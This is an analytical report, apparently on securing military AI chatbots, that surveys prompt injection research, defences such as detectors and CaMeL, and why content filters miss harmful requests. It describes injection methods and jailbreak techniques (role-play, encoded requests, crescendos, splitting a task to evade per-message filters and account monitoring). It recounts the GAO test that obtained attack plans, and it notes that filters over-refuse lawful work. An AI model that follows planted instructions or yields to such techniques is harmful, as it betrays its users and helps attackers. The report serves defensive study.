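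The formula overestimates every time, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts on each will break about 63% of them. But if attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, the average is still 1% per attempt, and 100 attempts on each will break only 1% of them. Opus 5's computer test is close to that extreme, with about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeding, all in the same scenario.

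The formula can also give too low a result because it assumes that p stays the same, whereas an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one.

Suppose an attacker sends one poisoned quotation to a thousand supply offices. If all the offices use the same model with the same settings, the attempts are also linked, so the quotation will tend to work in most offices or in hardly any. The chance of at least one success is then lower than the formula gives, but a success could affect hundreds of offices at once.

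### Two public competitions

Zou and colleagues ran their competition for a month in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs, with simulated tools and written policies to follow. Participants could attack in conversation or hide instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. An automated judge decided whether each attempt succeeded, and human experts reviewed appeals.

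Every model broke its policies repeatedly. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect ones 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit the worry that text from outsiders is more dangerous than text from the user.

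The researchers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attack made models break policy in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and after ten attacks most models had failed in nearly all of them. Many attacks also worked on models they weren't designed for, especially models from the same company. Attackers who can't freely practise on a military platform like GenAI.mil can therefore practise on public models from the companies that supply it. Bigger and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

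A later competition produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fall from 27.1% to 3.2% doesn't measure a year's progress, because this competition counted attempts instead of sessions and also required an attack to escape the user's notice. The overall rate of 3.4% of attempts in the 2025 competition is a closer comparison, though it mixes direct and indirect attacks. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

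### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks against it, but a developer can build a defence that stops every attack on the list and few others.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading such tests can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used methods that learn from failed attempts. In the search method, for instance, a language model proposes several wordings of an injection, software tries them on the defended chatbot and scores the results, and the model writes new wordings based on the best ones so far.

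Attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had kept the attack success rate as low as 1% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted injections. The search method succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, rose from 2% to 96%.

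The team also ran a contest, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to break the defences. They beat every defence they faced. On a subset of the same challenges, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every challenge.

These figures are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail at all, however much effort it took, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When they attacked detection programs, their search method had access to the detector's confidence score. Human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. The subcontractor who planted the white paragraph would see none of that and might get only one attempt. But a well-funded intelligence service could rehearse on a copy of a similar system first, and armed forces have to plan for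 such opponents.

### Recent figures from the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish prompt injection test results for their new models. Each company chooses the tests for its own products, so the results are better for comparing one company's models over time than for ranking companies.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against Astra in the company's internal tests, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks against Astra succeeded 0.01% of the time.

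Anthropic reports similar progress. In its coding test, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, both with extended reasoning on. The attacking software had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so the test was somewhat easier for Opus 5 to withstand than an attack developed against it would be. In browser tests without added safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, down from 31.5%. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, a very capable model, but 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

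Both companies also used attacks collected by Gray Swan. Anthropic puts the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, and OpenAI puts it at 8.5% for Astra. These figures aren't directly comparable because the companies used different selections of attacks, 1,130 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, while Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards.

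The choice of test can reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's internal results for the three GPT-5.6 models. Luna did best, with 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeding, and Sol did worst. When Anthropic ran the Gray Swan attacks, Luna did worst of the three, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. A procurement officer who had seen only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong model.

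### Teaching the model which instructions count

The most direct defence is to train a model to obey the operator's system prompt first, then the user, and to treat anything in a document or web page only as information. During training, an attacker program hides instructions in this material, and the developer rewards the model for finishing the user's task without following them.

A well-trained model on the logistics officer's computer would usually read the white paragraph, ignore it and write the summary she asked for. Training is attractive because she loses nothing and doesn't have to do anything. It probably explains much of the improvement reported in the system cards. But if the model does follow the paragraph's instructions, training does nothing to limit the damage.

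The results also depend heavily on the attacks used in training. Nasr and colleagues broke two models trained to resist injection, often by making the planted text look like a message from the system's operator. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on why this happens. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attacks neither had seen. At worst, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11 of 40 against the other.

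The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose ones it knew to be weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of its four set-ups. A supplier's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the supplier also says how varied those attacks were.

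Training can also make a model abandon a task whenever something in a document looks suspicious. The same researchers designed PIPETTE to prevent this. It rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check each action against the user's request. The retrained model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. Standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the vulnerable tasks.

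Operators who can't retrain a model can change the prompt instead, which is cheaper. Spotlighting adds markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the document. These are the two prompting defences that failed in more than 95% of the adaptive tests. The successful attacks often presented the malicious task as a necessary step towards what the user wanted, so reminding the model of the user's request didn't help. In the officer's case, the attacker could write in the white paragraph that the summary will be incomplete without the fuel schedule.

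### Programs that look for injections

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that reads incoming text and flags anything that resembles an injection. An organisation can add one without changing the chatbot. A detector on the officer's system would scan the PDF's text and might well flag a paragraph that tells a chatbot to search for fuel deliveries and put them in a web address.

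The attacker can reword the paragraph to sound like office routine. In one of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks, the planted text described a company policy of logging every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. A detector that blocked sentences like that would also block a lot of ordinary correspondence. The search method got past three of the four detectors, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers still think detectors are worth having, because they're easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

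Even a correct detection can disrupt work. If the detector discards the whole PDF, the officer loses the quotation along with the hidden paragraph. The Waterloo team measured this effect with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. In one test PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but Help Net Security reports that an agent using it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks while under attack. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a supply office could plant obvious injections in its mail so that the detector discards it.

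Developers' own detectors have improved. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports success rates for an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per test environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, and its newer ones to 1.4%. For Opus 5, Anthropic's "probes", which inspect material before the model acts on it, cut the success rate in coding from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4.

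Anthropic's strongest setup, called auto mode, adds another classifier that checks the model's actions before they run. In the officer's case, this classifier might stop the search for fuel deliveries even if the probes had missed the paragraph. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in one scenario with auto mode and 81 without it.

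Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate of about 2.3% would still produce it one time in twenty. Anthropic also argues that an attack must get past the two layers independently. If that were exactly right, and each layer missed 1% of attacks, both would miss only 0.01%. Nasr and colleagues' attacks also got past several detectors stacked together, which is a reason to doubt that the layers are independent, since an attacker can look for a single wording that gets past both.

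### Asking a person first

Software can also ask the user for approval before taking a risky step. If the officer's chatbot had asked to search her mailbox for fuel deliveries, she would probably have refused, because she had asked only for a summary of a thread about generator parts.

OpenAI's Astra card gives some evidence on whether it helps to give models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The company put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%.

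Those tests covered careless agents, so they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves under the influence of a hidden attack. OpenAI gave the policy to the model as an instruction, which leaves the model to decide when to request confirmation. An injection that can override the user's request might override that instruction too. It's safer for ordinary software to request confirmation, because a program that always stops before sending an email will do so regardless of what the model has read.

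Approval also takes time and attention. An officer who has to approve thirty searches a day will soon start clicking "yes" without reading, and the approval step will no longer protect against attacks. The request also has to show her the right detail. A box that reads "Display summary?" would not reveal that the summary contains an image whose web address includes fuel figures. And if the attack only changes the summary's content, the chatbot takes no unusual action for her to approve.

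### Limiting what the chatbot can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current job requires. For example, the officer's chatbot would have access only to the thread about generator parts. Ordinary access controls enforce this limit, so an attacker cannot bypass it with clever wording.

Ask Sage, which limits the Army data a model can reach, is a military example. If the officer's unit had not given the chatbot access to fuel records, the attack would not have found them. But if she needed records on both generator parts and fuel in the same session, the chatbot would need access to both, and the attack could succeed.

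There is little public evidence about Ask Sage's security, and most of it comes from its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, and one user, Andre Slonopas. Chaillan's claim in Marine Corps Times to have stopped every attack was about Chinese hackers in general, and he did not say how many attacks were prompt injections or how the company would know if one had worked. Liav Caspi's comparison to an insider locked in one room describes what the design should achieve, but the article cites no test of whether it does.

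Least privilege makes a chatbot less useful. Much of a chatbot's appeal is that it can search everything at once, and each restriction removes some of the questions it can answer. Someone also has to decide which data belongs to which task, and update those decisions as staff change jobs. Even then, the data the chatbot is allowed to access is still exposed.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

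A stricter design lets a chatbot read a stranger's document but prevents the document from influencing which actions the chatbot takes. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses one model that has access to the tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

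In the officer's case, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The planning model sees only her request to summarise the thread and list what she has to do. It writes a short program that fetches the messages in the thread, has the reading model summarise them, and displays the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one step at a time.
3. The reading model receives the messages and the PDF, including the white paragraph. Even if it follows the paragraph, it can't search the mailbox, and the program contains no step that searches for fuel deliveries.
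4. The software labels each piece of data with its origin. Before a step that could send data anywhere, it checks the labels against rules that the organisation has written, such as one that forbids showing outside pictures in text that came from a supplier.

The last check matters because the reading model could still put details from the thread itself into an image's web address. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a related limit of sandboxing, which restricts a program to permitted operations. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the chatbot send secrets in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL's rules can prevent this because they check where the data came from as well as whether the chatbot may send email.

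Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. In the revised version of their paper, it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That seven-point drop is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Their methods find words that change a model's behaviour, but such a change would not by itself add a step to CaMeL's program.

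But the guarantee covers only actions and the flow of data, so the attacker could still get the reading model to produce a false summary that hides the missed delivery dates from the officer. The design also handles some requests badly. If she asks the chatbot to "do what the supplier needs", the right steps depend on the supplier's message, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. The organisation also has to write the rules, and data will leak if they're too loose, while the officer will have to approve one step after another again if they're too strict.

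*Operationalizing CaMeL* also finds a weakness in the program that runs the plans. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language, and some Python features make it hard to verify in advance where data can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules. Microsoft has developed an approach similar to CaMeL, called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect injection "deterministically", meaning by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. The companies have not said publicly whether any chatbot on GenAI.mil uses such a design.

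### An unsolved problem with falling success rates

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection unsolved in autumn 2025, and that the company acknowledged that December that the problem might never be fully solved. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.5 that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others found that nobody can fully secure any AI system.

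Success rates have fallen a long way since then. Attacks from the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built in 2025 succeeded against most models within ten attempts. Claude models now resist nearly all of them, so Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Some of that improvement may reflect familiarity with known attacks, but success rates have also fallen in tests with attackers who adapt.

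Success rates can fall while the problem remains unsolved, because by "unsolved" OpenAI means that nobody can rule out a successful attack, and a lower success rate in a test can't change that. The falling rates show that the attackers in those tests now need more skill or more attempts. They are good evidence that a casual attack, such as a line copied from a website into a CV, will usually fail against the best current models, but weaker evidence about a patient opponent who has studied one particular system. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, though PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding them.

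The number of attempts also matters. At Astra's internal rate of 0.21%, a thousand hidden instructions would succeed about twice on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. This isn't a forecast for a real network, since TechRepublic points out that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and not the chance of an actual breach. But a platform with well over a million users will process a great many outside documents, and what an attacker gains from a rare success depends on what that user's chatbot can access.

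## Why do content filters let harmful answers through?

In a jailbreak, unlike an indirect prompt injection, the user wants the harmful answer, and content filters are supposed to block it. A filter has to classify a request as safe or dangerous from its words alone, and people with good and bad purposes often use the same words. Companies have made their filters much harder to get past on a few subjects, such as biological weapons. But in spring 2026, US government investigators obtained attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within hours.

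### Four layers, and how each one misses

Suppose a man wants to break into an arms store and asks a public chatbot how to disable the alarm. Depending on the product, up to four safeguards might stop him: the model's refusal training, a program that checks his request, a program that checks the answer, and the company's monitoring of his account.

Refusal training adjusts the model's weights by rewarding it for refusing harmful requests, until a refusal becomes its most probable response to similar requests. If a user asks a harmful question outright, a well-trained model will very probably refuse. But the developer can train on only a limited number of examples, and refusals become less reliable as requests become less like them. A model may refuse a question in English but answer it in a language that rarely appeared in its refusal training.

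The developer also trains the model to be helpful, and an attacker can exploit that by lying about their job. The man could claim to install alarms for a living. The model can't check this, and a real installer might ask the same question. Role-play works similarly, by presenting the request as part of a story or game. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

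Long conversations cause a different problem, because the model's own earlier answers stay in the context window. The man could start by asking how alarms work in general and, over twenty messages, narrow his questions to the arms store. By then the context contains many helpful answers about alarms, which make another one more likely. Security researchers call this a "crescendo".

The second layer, an input classifier, scores each request and blocks those above a set threshold. Like an injection detector, it is usually a smaller model, and developers train it only to sort requests, so a sympathetic story may affect it less. But because it is smaller, it may miss a harmful request written in a cipher that a large model can decode. An attacker can also split the task. The man could ask about the sensor, the wiring and the backup battery in three separate conversations. A hobbyist might send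 any of those questions, so a classifier that scores one message at a time would probably not block them.

An output classifier checks the model's answer rather than the user's request. This is useful because a disguised request often produces a plainly worded answer. The classifier can still miss a harmful answer if the attacker asks for that to be disguised too, or splits the task into parts that are each harmless on their own. Most chatbots also display an answer while the model is still generating it. Holding the answer back until the classifier has checked all of it makes every user wait, but if the check comes too late, the user has already read the answer. In GAO's test, two companies' chatbots removed parts of the chat history afterwards, which wouldn't have affected a user who had already saved the text. The auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors,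 according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations, so it could connect the man's three questions. GAO reported in a 2024 assessment that commercial developers said they monitored use of their models for violations, and one said it restricted the users responsible. But monitoring is slow, and in the 2026 test one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. A user can also open another account, or divide the work among several companies' chatbots so that no company sees all of it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread cyberattack that February, though it doesn't say whether the attacker did so to avoid detection.

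Someone also has to decide what to do about a suspicious account. OpenAI staff flagged a Canadian user whose conversations suggested possible violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police, according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Months later the user allegedly carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

### Why a 99% filter is mostly wrong when it blocks

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 legitimate ones. The filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

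The filter blocks 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also blocks 99,990 legitimate requests, because 1% of a very large number is still large. Of its 100,980 blocks, only 990 are correct, or 0.98%. In general, if a share h of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly blocks a share w of the rest, the share of its blocks that are correct is

ch / (ch + w(1 − h))

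When h is tiny, the wrongful blocks dominate the result unless w is tiny too.

The classifier gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold that the operator sets. The scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap, so a chemistry teacher's question about explosives may score higher than a bomber's carefully worded one. If the operator raises the threshold to block fewer legitimate requests, more harmful ones also get through. The table shows what might happen to the same 10 million requests at three thresholds.

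| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 10 | 99,990 | 0.98% |
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 499,950 | 0.2% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches nine more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones. An operator might accept that if each missed request could lead to a biological attack, but probably not if most of them ask for fireworks recipes. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and to reduce both at once, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

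A second check can reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose the operator sends everything that the middle setting flags to a slower, more accurate classifier, which confirms 98% of the harmful requests and clears 99% of the legitimate ones. Missed harmful requests rise from 10 to about 30, but wrongful blocks fall from 99,990 to about 1,000, and nearly half of the remaining blocks are correct. These figures assume that the second classifier doesn't tend to misclassify the same requests as the first.

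The figure of ten misses in the original example also holds only if nobody tries again. As with prompt injection, a determined person can keep rewording a blocked request, so the 99% catch rate is a poor guide to whether that person will eventually succeed.

### How GAO got attack plans from four chatbots

GAO's investigation is an example of such persistence. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the office to examine how people could misuse commercial AI, and GAO published the results on 18 November 2026. The investigators chose the four most-used platforms and did not tell the companies about the tests. They tested two chatbots, chosen at random, on a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

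GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four chatbots' safeguards responded to the investigators' requests, for example with a refusal. The investigators got past them with common techniques, including role-play, encoded requests, false claims of a legitimate purpose, and crescendos, in which requests escalate gradually. Each chatbot then provided usable information in less than 12 hours. Two produced instructions for a vehicle bomb, one suggested a drone attack on the grid, and one suggested an attack with firearms. All four named specific targets. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

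The investigators checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and interviewing experts. Walsh told Cybernews in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the device in one plan would detonate. GAO called the plans largely viable but did not test every instruction. Some of the output was wrong, including a map that put roads in the wrong place and a plan that overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target.

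Walsh also told Cybernews that the two bomb plans were completely free of hallucinations. That seems too strong, because IBTimes UK reports that one proposed attack date didn't match any scheduled event, and only the bomb plans gave exact dates. He may have meant only the instructions for the explosives.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO's investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated these contributions. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so the test couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope.

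This objection weakens GAO's most worrying claim. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that GAO accepted that the details "were not novel" and that many were available online, but said AI had cut work that could have taken weeks or months to hours. The time saving is the auditors' estimate, and nobody timed investigators doing the same work with a search engine. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare products. The test does show that people outside the companies could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots with known methods.

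Walsh said that GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, which counted a third as leading to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. He didn't name the company, but OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and judged that only three, or under 1%, fell short of its policies, yet GAO still got what it wanted. That rate comes from OpenAI's own review and depends on what counts as a failure. A list of public events is an acceptable answer for a tourist, but it can help an attacker choose a date. An attacker may need only a few forbidden answers if permitted answers supply the rest of the plan.

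All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI ran the requests again on the newer GPT-6 Astra and said the model refused those that had produced the three faulty responses. That is encouraging, but an investigator would have reworded the requests after the new refusals, and replaying the old ones doesn't test that. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it uses several protections because it assumes that any single one can fail, and it asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened its training and moderation.

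### Misses without a disguise

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested something closer to an ordinary conversation. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Unlike GAO's investigators, who had disguised their purpose, these researchers left clues to theirs. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts contained racist and antisemitic cues and the vocabulary of "incel" forums, where men express hostility towards women.

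The chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The differences between products were large:

- Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%.
- ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*.
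- Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses.

GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that the other eight chatbots all helped in more than half of their responses. Grok was not among the ten.

Gizmodo noted that the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour, and CCDH campaigns for tighter controls on technology companies. Eighteen scenarios can't show how often chatbots help violent people in general. The study's definition of help also included information such as campus maps, which students use every day. A filter that examines only the latest message would find just a request for a map. To refuse it, the chatbot has to connect the request with what the boy wrote earlier.

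The gap between Claude and Perplexity is too wide to be due to chance. It suggests that many of these misses came from companies' choices about training and thresholds, and better filters were already possible in 2025. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests.

### How much harder filters can become

Anthropic has shown that a company can reduce misses on a narrow subject. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first wrote a "constitution" that lists what is allowed and what is forbidden. A language model then generated examples of both, which the researchers had translated and reworded in the style of known jailbreaks. Training on these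 examples exposes the classifiers to unfamiliar languages and wording before an attacker tries them.

In a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took 23.7% more computation. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants still got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

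Anthropic's next version, published in January 2026, works in two stages. A test that needs little computation examines all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. By Anthropic's own figures, the system wrongly blocks about 0.05% of ordinary requests and requires much less extra computation. The classifiers cover few subjects, and they were not built for GAO's scenarios, a conventional bomb and an attack on the grid.

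The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than 7 hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. But they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work will discourage a casual user but not an intelligence service, and once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it until the company notices.

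Automation may also bring the effort of finding a jailbreak back down. In February 2026 the institute's researchers described an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The method sends a huge number of requests, most of which the filter blocks. The attack would be obvious to a company that monitors accounts, but one that examines each request separately would see only a series of successful blocks. Account monitoring is therefore useful even before the filter fails, because it can catch an attacker who is still looking for a jailbreak.

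None of these layers will stop someone who has the model's weights, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing and leave out the classifiers. US Department of Homeland Security researchers showed Congress AI models with their safety mechanisms disabled, and the models generated instructions for terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Armed forces that build on openly published models, as the Chinese researchers did with ChatBIT, can do the same. Better filters on commercial chatbots mostly affect people who don't have a comparable model of their own.

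### Help for a force's adversaries

Adversaries already use commercial AI chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) highlights an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces. According to Financial Express' *Iran used Claude AI to target US Navy warships*, the operator had Claude compile public material, including photographs and commercial satellite images, and develop targeting recommendations from it. The operator also sought research on weaknesses in ships' software.

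The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* describes a user in China who built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, then added 12 targets in Taiwan to the simulation. It also describes a group in northern Yemen that developed guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic said its safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, "but not all of them". According to Mint's *Anthropic says Iran, Russia used Claude for weapons research*, the group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the rocket had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service.

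These cases show how hard it is to judge purpose from a request. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that users don't announce their aims "in a comic book kind of way". Much of the code that guides a missile resembles code for a civilian rocket or drone, and programmers normally develop it in small pieces. Some of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, and the company couldn't always tell whether their research was legitimate.

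The cases in Anthropic's report show that some users got useful answers from a commercial chatbot for long enough to build software with them. Anthropic banned accounts after detecting the activity, but by then the users already had whatever Claude had produced. The report is the only source for most of these details. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is. They also don't show what the users could have done without Claude.

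An armed force can share intelligence with the chatbot companies and plan for adversaries who work faster, but securing its own platform won't stop an adversary from using someone else's. Crews and public affairs offices may also need to reconsider which photographs they publish, because an analyst with a chatbot can compare far more of them. Phishing will probably improve too. Mint reports that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia's intelligence services, used Claude to help write phishing emails to military intelligence and defence organisations.

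### Misuse by an insider

An insider on a platform like GenAI.mil can give a more convincing false pretext than an outsider, because a soldier may have a real professional reason to ask about explosives or the weak points of a power station. Companies may also relax their filters for users they trust. SpaceXAI told GAO that its moderation varies between accounts and that it considered the investigators' paid US accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones. If a military product treats all its users as low risk, its filters will miss more of an insider's harmful requests. The companies have not said publicly how they set the thresholds on GenAI.mil.

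The military also has an advantage because it knows who its users are. A service member who loses access can't easily return under a new identity, as a banned member of the public can by opening another account. Commanders can question the service member or suspend a clearance, which an AI company can't do. Account monitoring could therefore work better on a military platform than on a public one.

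But the base-rate problem applies to monitoring too. If the department's roughly 500,000 near-daily users each sent ten requests a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of requests would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day. Security staff couldn't investigate them all, so they would have to raise the threshold or look only at repeated flags, and a patient insider could stay below either limit. Lowering the threshold would also block more soldiers who have lawful reasons to ask about weapons.

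An insider could also get dangerous technical knowledge from a public chatbot at home and use the military one only for internal information. A request to summarise the guard arrangements at a base contains nothing a violence filter forbids, and an officer planning a visit might send the same request. In that case, it is more useful to limit which documents each person's chatbot can search.

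## When do filters block lawful military work, and who decides?

Content filters also block soldiers' requests when their lawful work sounds like a crime. In a 2026 test of questions likely to provoke refusals, some commercial models refused more than 95%. An armed force can remove some of these limits itself, but the model's maker controls others. The US Defense Department and Anthropic are in court over two contract terms.

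### The same question from a soldier and an attacker

A bomb-disposal technician finds a homemade mine and asks a chatbot what might set it off when he takes it apart. The person who built the mine could ask the same question to make it harder to disarm.

A combat medic might ask a chatbot how much of a strong painkiller she can give a wounded man before it stops his breathing. Nurses ask public chatbots the same question, but so do people who are thinking of suicide, and the safest reply to them is a refusal and a helpline number.

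An officer playing the enemy in a military exercise might ask a chatbot where to ambush the other side's fuel convoy. The officer needs a realistic answer because the other side learns little from fighting a weak enemy.

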